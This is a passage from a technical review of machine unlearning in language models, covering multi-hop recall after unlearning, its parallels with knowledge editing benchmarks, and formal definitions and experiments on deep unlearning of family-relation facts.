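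*GONE* suggests that the effect of unlearning on multi-hop questions depends on the model and method. It trains only on single-hop questions, and its scores can be converted to the same measure as forget quality. Under NPO, Llama-3-8B lost 61% of its recall on direct questions but only 33% on multi-hop ones. Under gradient ascent, Mistral-7B lost 98% on direct questions and 47% on multi-hop ones, so some multi-hop recall can survive even when direct forgetting is nearly complete. Under NPO, Mistral lost nearly all its recall on both, though its multi-hop recall was only about 0.42 out of 1 before unlearning, which left less to lose. All the retained facts in *GONE* are single-hop, so its results can't show whether NPO removed particular chains or damaged Mistral's ability to follow any chain.

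### Why the answers survive

A model can answer a multi-hop question by writing out each step before the answer, or it can answer at once and do any reasoning internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. Forgetting a link should have the most predictable effect when the model has to write the link down. Evidence on latent reasoning suggests that models often don't use the link the way the requirement assumes.

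The model may have memorized the answer directly. Its training data may contain the sentence "Tesla's CEO, who was born in Pretoria, ...", so it could answer without working out who the CEO is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show this kind of memorization in a small transformer trained from scratch on made-up facts. The transformer quickly became near-perfect on the two-hop questions in its training data but still failed new ones built from the same facts. It learned to combine facts only after much more training.

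Models are also bad at latent reasoning, so when they succeed, memorized answers are a more likely explanation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that puts the necessary facts in the prompt. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more say who was born in the same year as whom, and a final sentence asks for someone's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even among models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, none reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. This evidence is indirect, because combining facts in a prompt is a different task from combining facts stored in the parameters. The models had also received only general-purpose pretraining.

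A second explanation is that the model may hold two copies of the same fact. Zhang and colleagues taught their small model every single-hop fact but gave it two-hop examples built from only some of them. It eventually answered new two-hop questions if the last link was a fact used in these examples, but never if the last link was a fact it had seen only on its own, even though it knew that fact perfectly.

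Their explanation is that the model looks up the job in different layers for the two kinds of question. The model has eight layers, which process a question in order. Given "Camila Flores, child, job", the lower layers work out that the child is Wyatt by about the fifth layer, and the upper layers must then look up Wyatt's job. Given the single-hop question "Wyatt Ross, job", the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output. Training on the single-hop fact therefore stores "Wyatt is a baker" in the lower layers, where the last step of a two-hop question can't use it, so the upper layers have to learn it separately.

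Two experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the missing single-hop facts, presented as the internal representations these layers would receive in a two-hop question. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had been failing. They also made the upper and lower halves of the network share parameters, so that both steps drew on one store of facts, and the model generalized to every type of two-hop question.

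Their account suggests how an answer might survive unlearning, though they didn't unlearn anything themselves. Suppose the target is Wyatt's job, the last link in the question about Camila's child. Training the model to fail "What is Wyatt's job?" may change only the copy of the fact used for single-hop questions, so the model could still answer the two-hop question from the copy in its upper layers. If the target is instead the first link, from Camila to Wyatt, there is only one copy, because the lower layers work out "Wyatt" for both the single-hop and the two-hop question. But an unlearning method may leave that copy intact and only stop the upper layers from putting the name into words. The model can then still answer the two-hop question, which doesn't require the name in words. This fits the evidence from Wang, Jing and colleagues that intermediate layers often still contain the target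 fact after unlearning.

If this is right, the position of the forgotten link should affect which methods work, so tests should report results by position. Choi and colleagues give a single average over all positions. A method that changes only the output step would probably do worst on questions where the forgotten link comes first.

Larger models don't seem to follow the steps so neatly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions of two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly. It used a technique that copies a model's internal activation into another prompt, where the model can put into words what the activation encodes. At the last token of three-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer could be read at around layer 5 on average, while the intermediate entities appeared only at around layers 15 and 18. If the model worked through the chain in order, the intermediate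 entities should appear first. The result fits a model that associates the words of the question directly with the answer, although finding an answer at a layer doesn't prove that the model worked it out there.

Reasoning aloud differs from latent reasoning because the model must state each intermediate answer. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a method for training better latent reasoning did about as well on two-hop questions as writing out the steps. It beat other latent reasoning methods by more than 20% when the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts, and by more than 7% in a second setting. So ordinary latent reasoning is considerably weaker than reasoning aloud, and the same unlearned model may behave differently depending on whether it writes out its steps.

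Asking a model to write out its reasoning could make it seem to have forgotten either more or less. If unlearning has left the model unable to say "Camila's child is Wyatt", written reasoning forces it through that broken step, and it should fail questions that it could have answered from a memorized shortcut. But a model with weak latent reasoning may fail a two-hop question when it answers immediately and succeed when it writes out its steps, if the target fact survives in some form that the unlearning didn't reach. Testing only immediate answers would make unlearning look successful in the second model, while testing only written reasoning could miss the shortcut in the first. Evaluations should test both modes and compare each result with the original model's in the same mode.

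### When the model learned the consequence separately

The hardest case for the requirement is a consequence that the model learned independently of the forgotten fact. Suppose a local newspaper once reported that Camila Flores's son is a baker, without naming him, and the model learned this from the article. The developer then removes the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, and the model still answers that Camila's child is a baker. FaithUn's definition would count this as a failure because the question maps to a chain that contains the target, even though the model can answer from what it learned in the article.

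On one view, the model should forget the answer too. Camila presumably cares what other people can find out about her family, and it makes no difference to her whether the model worked out her child's job or read it somewhere. But this argument would also justify removing anything else about her family that she might object to, even if it had no connection to the fact in her request.

The opposite view is that the article belongs in the retain set, because it is a separate piece of information with its own source and nobody has asked for its removal. A model retrained without the target fact would presumably keep it too. If Camila wants it removed, she can make another request. This seems the better default for a consequence that reveals only part of the target. The article reveals that Camila has a son who bakes, but the link to Wyatt is gone.

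The default of keeping a consequence that the model learned separately is less convincing when that consequence reveals the whole target. Suppose the article had instead said that Xavier Ross's wife has a son called Wyatt. The article would still be an independent source that doesn't mention Camila, but anyone who knows whom Xavier married could infer exactly what Camila asked the developer to remove. Keeping the fact would follow the letter of her request but defeat most of its purpose.

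When a real model still answers correctly after unlearning, current tests can rarely show whether it used the forgotten link, a memorized shortcut or an independent source, because nobody can check all the training data. A researcher could tell these apart with invented facts by training one model on the chain alone and another on the chain plus a separate statement of its consequence, then unlearning the same link in both. If the first model loses the answer and the second keeps it, the method has removed the link and left the independent source intact. If both keep it, the method has probably failed to remove the link. If both lose it, the method has removed more than the link.

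## The parallel with knowledge editing

Choi and colleagues took their multi-hop questions from research on knowledge editing, which tries to replace one fact in a trained model with another. A developer might edit a model because a country has a new prime minister. An edit changes the triple (s, r, o) to (s, r, o\*), where o\* is the new object. Much of the work on editing assumes that a model should also update whatever follows from the new fact. If deleting a fact is a kind of edit, the same assumption should hold for unlearning.

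### Ripple effects

Early tests of editing checked whether the model gave the new answer to several wordings of the question and whether unrelated facts survived. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) argued that this wasn't enough. It defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the triples a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change many other facts, such as the country of the Colosseum and the language of Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change far fewer.

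The RippleEdits benchmark has 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Half of the 4,000 are real facts that had recently been added to Wikidata. The rest are invented changes, 1,000 to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 to facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on facts within two hops of it. The questions fall into six categories, which the researchers illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

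| Category | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
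| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's parameters. ROME rewrites part of one layer, MEMIT extends this to several layers and many facts, and MEND trains a second network to shape each update. The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The methods handled aliases fairly well, but logical generalization was often poor, especially for well-known subjects. On the GPT-J model, ROME scored 53.8% in that category for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. The best method put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the parameters. It scored 29 points higher than ROME on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

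Their error analysis is more useful for thinking about deletion than their scores. They sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and produced something wrong or unrelated in 34.5%. All three count as failures when a fact is edited, but after a deletion only the old answer would clearly be a failure, at least for questions that depend on the deleted fact. So a low score on an editing benchmark doesn't show that the model still gives answers that follow from the old fact.

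### Multi-hop questions after an edit

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. They kept the chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact, had ChatGPT write three questions about each chain, and then changed one or more facts per chain. One dataset has 9,218 chains with invented changes, and another has 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. For example, if the UK's head of government changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

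The main experiments used a sample of 3,000 chains with invented changes. The last two columns give the percentage of chains for which GPT-J answered at least one of the three questions correctly.

| Version of GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
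| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model could recall nearly all the new facts but could rarely use them to answer multi-hop questions. The gap was wider for edits based on real-world changes, where the model recalled 100% of the edited facts but answered 0.3% of multi-hop questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that editing methods like MEMIT hard-code facts into the model by changing its weights locally, without integrating them into the rest of its knowledge.

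The 40.5% figure counts old answers, which are correct before editing, while the 7.0% figure counts new answers, which are correct afterwards. A model that fails after the edit may still name Boris Johnson's wife, or it may name nobody. MQuAKE therefore shows that new facts fail to spread, but it doesn't measure how often the model still gives the old answers, which is what matters for unlearning.

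Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model unchanged, stores the edits in a list, splits each question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the closest edit. With GPT-J, it answered 38.9% of the questions correctly when the list held the edits for one chain, and 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000 chains. MUNCH, the unlearning method of Choi and colleagues, has nearly the same design but refuses to answer where MeLLo corrects the answer.

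### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

Methods that change parameters have since become better at keeping an edit from damaging other facts, but they have improved much less at spreading it to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) compares MEMIT with its successor AlphaEdit on 100 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit raised the preservation score from 0.07 to 1.00, but the logical generalization score only from 0.19 to 0.21. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category and uses explicit logical rules to spread edits further. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that its method outperformed AlphaEdit in five of the six categories and tied with it on aliases, using an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model.

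All three methods in *SUIT* scored zero on Compositionality II, where the edited fact is the last link in the chain, but between 0.26 and 0.50 on Compositionality I, where it is the first. This fits the explanation from Zhang, Wang and colleagues that a model needs a separate copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it as a last step. *CaKE* (2025) describes MEMIT and AlphaEdit as editing early layers, whereas IFMET edits both early and late layers to improve multi-hop reasoning. But the three zeros could also come from a small number of usable questions, and Cohen and colleagues found no such gap for ROME on GPT-2 (37.9% and 37.7%). *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop from 359 with it in the second, which is the right way to test whether the edit's position matters.

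Giving the model the new fact in the prompt still works better than changing its parameters. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on the same subjects from RippleEdits. Retrieval, which looks up the relevant edit and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.44 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME. Retrieval also scored highest on GPT-J, at 0.40.

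Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores only the edits that worked, which were between 18 and 99 of 100 depending on the model and method. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the questions meant to test propagation appear word for word in the edit, so a model can answer some of those questions correctly by repeating the new fact.

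Retrieval doesn't solve the problem for deletion because a deletion, unlike an edit, doesn't come with a sentence that the developer wants the model to use. Storing a list of forbidden facts has the same drawback here as in MUNCH.

### Replacing a fact and deleting one

Suppose one developer edits the Flores facts so that Camila's only child is Nora Hale, a teacher, instead of Wyatt Ross, a baker, while another only deletes the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child.

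| Question | Before | After the edit | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Camila's child? | Wyatt Ross | Nora Hale | No answer better than a guess |
| What is the job of Camila's child? | Baker | Teacher | Disputed |
| What is Wyatt's job? | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Who is Wyatt's father? | Xavier Ross | Unsettled | Disputed |
| Who is Camila's husband? | Xavier Ross | Unsettled | Disputed |

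After the edit, a tester can mark one answer as right, because the edit gives Nora's name and the model already stores the fact that she is a teacher. The deletion gives no replacement for the fact it removes. "Teacher", "pilot" and "I don't know" would all show that the model had lost the link, so a tester who accepts only one of them has added a requirement that the request didn't contain.

The reason for requiring consistency is also different. After the edit, a model that still answers "baker" contradicts the new fact. After the deletion, "Camila's child is a baker" is still true and contradicts nothing the model retains. The objection to that answer must be that it reveals something Camila wanted to hide. That may be a good objection, but it is about disclosure, so the argument for consistency in editing doesn't support it.

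Editing and deep unlearning also work in the two opposite directions that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* distinguishes. Editing works forward, from Camila to Nora to Nora's job, while deep unlearning works backward, from the target to Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father. Working backward involves more branches. Wu and colleagues list ten rules for concluding that one person is another's child, three of which go through a sister. If the model knew that Wyatt had a sister whose mother was Camila, it could still deduce the target after the marriage was removed. A backward search also requires choosing which true facts to give up, while a forward search only has to find an answer.

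This accurately describes how researchers test the two tasks, but a consistent editor also has to work backward to the facts that imply the old answer. After the edit, Xavier is still Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, so the kinship rule still makes Wyatt her child, although Nora is now supposed to be her only child. The editor must give up one of the two facts about Xavier or decide that Wyatt comes from an earlier marriage, and the edit doesn't determine which.

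The same difficulty appears in RippleEdits. In the example for relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a brother, Carminowe. But one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues use to generate test questions gives siblings the same mother, so Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's. Either answer is defensible, and so is treating the two as half-brothers.

### Whether rational revision has a standard

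Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this kind of indeterminacy is common. Editing is a form of belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, including by giving up a belief without replacing it. Philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades without agreeing on a theory. The paper lists twelve open problems, which concern what a correct edit would be, how to build benchmarks, and whether language models have editable beliefs.

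The knowledge editing problem closest to deletion is that new information can be consistent with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, Canadian or from another country, and there is no agreed way of ranking the options. Hase and colleagues note that claims like "It is not the case that X" often have this effect. If the UK Prime Minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it's hard to say what address the model should give.

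Deleting a fact resembles negating it, but deletion leaves open whether the fact is true. Negating the claim that Wyatt is Camila's child rules it out, whereas after a deletion its rational probability should depend on the remaining evidence. If the model retains the fact that Wyatt's father is Camila's husband, that probability is high. A perfectly rational model would therefore infer the deleted fact again, which deep unlearning is meant to prevent. Rational revision can be the standard for a deletion only if someone has already decided which evidence to delete too.

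Hase and colleagues also tested editing in a setting where the correct answers can be calculated. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about entities from Wikidata, in which some facts make others likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the correct probability of each answer before and after an edit. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the language model gave the new answer 1% of the time, although it recalled the edited fact every time. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

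Their setting could also provide a standard for deletion. A researcher could leave out the sentences about where a person studied and recompute the probabilities. But the Bayesian model, as built, predicts occupations from universities, not the reverse. It could show how the deletion should change the probabilities for the person's occupation, but not how much a remaining occupation reveals about the university.

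Several of the other problems carry over to deletion:

- What a piece of evidence supports depends on background beliefs. How strongly Xavier's marriage points to Camila depends on how common the model takes stepchildren to be.
- People find it hard to say how probable one fact makes another, and experts can reasonably disagree. Deletion needs such judgements for every fact that might support the target.
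- Models express uncertainty both in their probabilities and in their words, and a method may change only one of these. Choi and colleagues saw this when they trained Phi to prefer "I don't know" and the right answer often still ranked first.
- A model may simulate many different authors instead of holding one set of beliefs. For an editor, this makes it unclear whose belief to change. A deletion has to work for all of them, because an attacker needs only one that still gives the answer.

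Other problems with editing mostly don't apply to deletion. Hase and colleagues worry about edits with unknowable consequences, such as making a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, but deleting a true fact never requires the model to accept a false picture of the world. They also complain that benchmarks rarely test whether editing can correct a model's mistakes, but a deletion normally targets something the model has right. Whether a model really has beliefs also matters less, since Camila's complaint is about what people can get out of the model.

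Editing and unlearning both risk changing facts close to the target. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) examined five editing methods and found more unwanted changes when the facts to be preserved lay closer to the edited one inside the model. Close ties could also reduce the wanted changes when neighbouring facts needed different new answers. The paper treats these patterns only as correlations. If they hold for unlearning, removing one of two close facts, such as Wyatt's job and the fact that he is Camila's child, should also tend to cause unwanted changes to the other. The conflict between new answers may not arise, because a deletion doesn't assign any.

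## Supporting facts and deep unlearning

A developer who deletes a fact from a model must decide what to do with the facts that imply it, just as an editor who changes a fact must decide what to do with related ones. Wu and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether the developer has removed enough. They treat a model's knowledge as a set of triples, add rules by which some triples imply others, and check whether the rules can still derive the deleted fact from the remaining triples.

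### The definitions

The rule behind the Flores example is

$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\wedge(Y,\text{father},Z)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y)$$

Substituting Camila for X, Wyatt for Y and Xavier for Z gives the target fact. A set of facts is deductively closed when applying the rules adds no new facts. The deductive closure of a knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ under a rule set $\mathcal{R}$, written $\Omega(\mathcal{K},\mathcal{R})$, is the smallest deductively closed set that contains $\mathcal{K}$. One can build it by applying every rule wherever it fits, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears, so it includes facts that take several steps to derive.

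Let k be the target fact, and let $U_k$ be the set of facts that a method removes when someone asks it to forget k. The method deeply unlearns k if

$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k,\ \mathcal{R})$$

Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost k but the closure still contains it. Whether this happens depends on the rules. With no rules, the closure is just the retained facts, so removing k is enough. Adding a rule may require removing more facts, but never fewer. Under this definition, a method fails if k follows from the retained facts, even if the model could never derive it unaided.

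A model that has forgotten everything passes this test, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set $U_k^*$. Removing the whole set blocks the target, and removing only part of it doesn't:

$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k^*,\ \mathcal{R})\quad\text{and}\quad k\in\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})\ \text{ for every } U\subsetneq U_k^*$$

A target often has several such sets, because a rule with two premises stops working when either one is missing. (Theorists of belief revision study much the same operation under the name of kernel contraction.)

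A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt has a sister, Iris, whose father is Xavier. Removing Camila's marriage still blocks every route to the target. Removing Xavier as Wyatt's father is no longer enough, because the rules still imply that Iris is Camila's child through Xavier, and that Wyatt is also her child because Iris is his sister. The developer would also have to remove the link between Wyatt and Iris or the one between Iris and Xavier. This set is larger but still minimal, since restoring either fact would bring the target back, and neither set is preferred under the definition.

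### Recall and accuracy in the Flores family

Wu and colleagues score each method on two measures. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of all minimal deep unlearning sets for the target. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for whichever set it came closest to completing:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U_k^*\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{|U_k\cap U_k^*|}{|U_k^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the facts outside that best-matching set that survived:

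$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k^*)\setminus U_k|}{|\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k^*|}$$

A method that removed exactly one minimal set would score 1 on both. To see how a less exact method scores, suppose a model holds ten facts about the family. The rules are the one above and inverse rules, by which each family fact follows from its inverse.

| Fact | In the father set | In the husband set | Removed by the method |
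|---|---|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt (target) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xavier's child is Wyatt | Yes | No | No |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | No | Yes | No |
| Xavier's wife is Camila | No | Yes | No |
| Wyatt's job | No | No | Yes |
| Wyatt's birthplace | No | No | No |
| Camila's birth year | No | No | No |
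| Xavier's birth year | No | No | No |

The target has two minimal sets. Each contains the target, its inverse, and one of the two pairs of supporting facts. The method removed three of the four facts in the father set and two of the four in the husband set, so its recall is the higher fraction, 3/4. Six facts lie outside the father set, and the method also removed one of them, Wyatt's job, so its accuracy is 5/6.

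Those are respectable scores, but the target still follows from the facts the model retains. "Xavier's child is Wyatt" implies "Wyatt's father is Xavier" by an inverse rule, and combined with the marriage, this makes Wyatt Camila's child. Another method that removed the mother fact and both father facts but not the target would also score 3/4 on recall, even though its model would still answer "Wyatt" when asked who Camila's child is.

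Recall equals 1 exactly when a method has deeply unlearned the target. Under rules like these, removing facts never creates a new inference, so a method that removes a whole minimal set has blocked the target even if it also removes other facts. Conversely, if a method has blocked the target, restoring the removed facts one at a time, wherever the target stays blocked, leaves a minimal set that the method had removed in full. Any recall below 1 therefore means that the target can still be deduced, whether the score is 0.1 or 0.9. Wu and colleagues describe recall as the extent of deep unlearning, and it does measure how much of the job a method has done, but not how well the fact is protected. A yes-or-no result would be more informative about protection and take less computation, since it only requires building the closure of the retained facts and checking whether it contains the target.

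### Finding the minimal sets

Exact recall requires the best match among all minimal sets, and the number of sets can grow very quickly as the choices multiply. Wu and colleagues point out that this search can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They sample sets instead:

1. Start a list with the target. Find every combination of facts in the closure that implies the target by a single rule. If a combination has no member on the list yet, add one at random.
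2. Do the same for each fact added, since the rules could otherwise restore it, until there are no more facts to process. Drop any fact that the model never held and that appeared only in the closure.
3. Go through the list in random order and drop a fact if the rest still block the target without it. Repeat until a full pass drops nothing.
4. Run the whole procedure again with new random choices, and keep each different set.

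In the Flores family, the target follows from the mother fact alone and from the husband and father facts together. The algorithm must therefore add the mother fact to the list, and it then picks the husband or father fact at random. If it picks the father fact, it must also add "Xavier's child is Wyatt", which implies the father fact, and the result is the father set. Picking the husband fact leads to the husband set in the same way.

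For more than half of the facts in the researchers' dataset, the algorithm finds between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove, but it may miss others. A method that removes every fact in a missed set would get a recall below 1 and lose accuracy, even though it was right to remove those facts. Estimated recall can therefore be too low but never too high.

### What four methods achieved

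The 700 facts about invented people described earlier make up the EDU-RELAT dataset. The family facts cover four generations and eleven relations, such as child, husband, nephew and aunt. The biographical facts give birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and none of the 48 rules applies to them. Wu and colleagues picked five target facts for each relation, 55 in all, and unlearned each one separately from each of four fine-tuned models.

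The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO, the task vector method and Who's Harry Potter, which is named after the paper in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich introduced it. Who's Harry Potter overtrains a copy of the model on the target and then lowers the probability of whichever words the overtraining made more likely. The researchers varied how strongly each method unlearned and recorded the accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8. The table gives the average over the 55 targets.

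| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. When the researchers required a recall of at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2. Deep unlearning of one fact can require removing more than ten others, but at this accuracy the model also lost roughly 160 of the 690 or so facts it should have kept. When they instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, the best recall was 0.75, again for gradient ascent on Llama 2. Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Who's Harry Potter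 did badly because it changes only the words that overtraining made more likely, so its recall stopped rising even when the researchers increased its strength.

These figures come from the paper's November 2024 version, so they aren't directly comparable with results on the later 862-fact dataset that Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri used.

A recall of 0.8 or 0.9 still leaves the target deducible, and the accuracies in the table would probably be lower if the methods had to reach a recall of 1. However, the estimated recall may sometimes be too low, as explained above. Neither problem changes the main finding that these methods don't deeply unlearn a fact without heavy losses elsewhere. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* found a similar trade-off in a different setting. On its MQuAKE questions, a method called PALU achieved a forget quality of 93.0% and resisted most attempts to recover the facts, but it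 roughly halved Llama-3.1-8B's score on a hard reasoning test.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about the methods. The researchers gave each method only the target fact, without identifying which facts support it or which should survive. Gradient ascent therefore had no information that Xavier's marriage mattered and his birth year didn't. The low scores show that forgetting doesn't automatically spread to logically related facts, but not that a model would struggle to forget a complete minimal set if a developer listed it. Wu and colleagues leave this case, in which the developer knows the rules and the whole knowledge base, to future work.

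The researchers report that larger models did better, and suggest that these models have a better inherent understanding of how facts are related. In the table, every method except Who's Harry Potter does better on both Llama models than on either small one. The other measure, recall at an accuracy of at least 0.8, is less consistent. The task vector method reached 0.61 on GPT2-XL and 0.49 on Phi-1.5, against 0.58 on Llama 2 and 0.48 on Llama 3, so the larger models had no advantage there. The four models also differ in much more than size, including their training data and age. A more direct test of the explanation would compare supporting facts with other facts about the same people, and check whether larger models lose the supporting ones more often.

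The accuracy scores do not show a difference between the two kinds of fact. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of the family facts did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the family facts being closer to the targets, which are also family facts. The form of the questions may also contribute, because every family question has one of eleven answers. For example, the triple (Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry) becomes the question "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", with the answer "Father". A method that makes a model less likely to say "father" for one pair of people may have the same effect on other pairs.

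The question form also limits how well the test measures disclosure, because it includes Wyatt's name. A person trying to find out who Camila's child is wouldn't have that name. A model could fail "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" and still correctly complete "Camila Flores's child is".

A model that fails every form of a question may still retain the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on facts one after another and examining those it could no longer answer correctly. Among these, facts learned from one repeated statement kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. The model mostly gave the newest fact as its answer instead. If unlearning works similarly, a supporting fact may count as removed when the model has only stopped outputting it.

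The test is also limited by its use of fine-tuned facts. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on some facts could restore 88% of their earlier accuracy on information learned in pretraining. It also suggests that testing on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Real facts also differ in how often, and in how many wordings, they appear in a model's training data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them in several wordings and everything else in only one. A widely reported marriage might therefore be harder to remove than the private fact it supports.

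### The argument for removing supporting facts

Common benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE don't test whether related knowledge can reconstruct a target, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* points out. Whether they should depends on an argument that Wu and colleagues make briefly and that has four premises:

- Someone can get the supporting facts out of the model.
- The supporting facts imply the target.
- Someone who has the supporting facts can work out the target.
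- Forgetting only the target achieves little if someone can still work it out.

If all four hold, unlearning should also remove enough supporting facts to block the deduction.

The supporting facts are easy to extract in the Flores family. A user can ask who Camila's husband is and then who his children are, and the model is supposed to keep answering both questions. Longer deductions are less reliable because errors add up. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets two supporting facts right 81% of the time but five only 59% of the time. A patient user can offset some of these errors by checking one deduction against another.

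A more serious objection is that the supporting facts may be easy to find without the model. Suppose Camila's marriage is on a public register. Removing the husband set then satisfies the definition of deep unlearning, which counts only the facts in the model, but anyone who looks at the register can still combine the marriage with the model's answers about Wyatt's father. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat public facts as part of the knowledge base and as impossible to remove, which in this case leaves only the father set to remove. If the register of births is also public, removing facts from the model cannot prevent the deduction.

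**Whether the supporting facts imply the target.** The husband-and-father rule is only probable, as noted earlier, and some of the other rules in EDU-RELAT are worse. One of the ten printed rules for concluding that B is A's child requires only that A's child is C and B's wife is C, which would make every son-in-law a son. Another does the same for daughters-in-law. A fact about a man's marriage can therefore count as support for a false claim about his parents, and a method may score badly for keeping that fact. The list also omits the husband-and-father rule, although it is supposed to contain every rule for concluding that someone is a child.

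Strict rules also miss real evidence. In EDU-RELAT, people take their father's surname whenever their father is in the network, and children are usually born in the same state as a parent. After a method has removed the whole father set, the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that there is a Wyatt Ross, perhaps born in the same state as Camila and a plausible number of years after her. None of the 48 rules uses surnames or birth years, so the deletion counts as deep. But someone looking for Camila's child could reasonably guess Wyatt, though he could also be Xavier's nephew. Wei and colleagues address this kind of problem with a test that accounts for correlations and the model's confidence.

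Strict rules can require too much unlearning in some cases and too little in others. I expect requiring too little to matter more in practice, because real documents contain many surnames, addresses and dates that suggest a relationship without proving it.

Language models are often poor at combining facts they hold. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that a model can recall some facts without being able to build new ones on them, and the latent reasoning tests described earlier point the same way. A model that retains both facts about Xavier may therefore never name Wyatt as Camila's child. Superficial unlearning still fails against a person who asks two questions and draws the conclusion, or a program that does the same for every family in the model. The model's weakness at combining facts matters only if the worry is that it will reveal the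 target on its own. In that case the closure demands too much, and a better test would be to ask the unlearned model for the target directly and let it write out its reasoning.

Superficial unlearning, which removes only the target fact, still gives some protection. A casual user who asks for the name of Camila's child no longer gets it, and someone who persists can infer a probable answer, but the model never states it. That may be all Camila wants if she is worried about strangers who happen to ask about her. It helps her much less if she is hiding from a particular person, who will ask follow-up questions.

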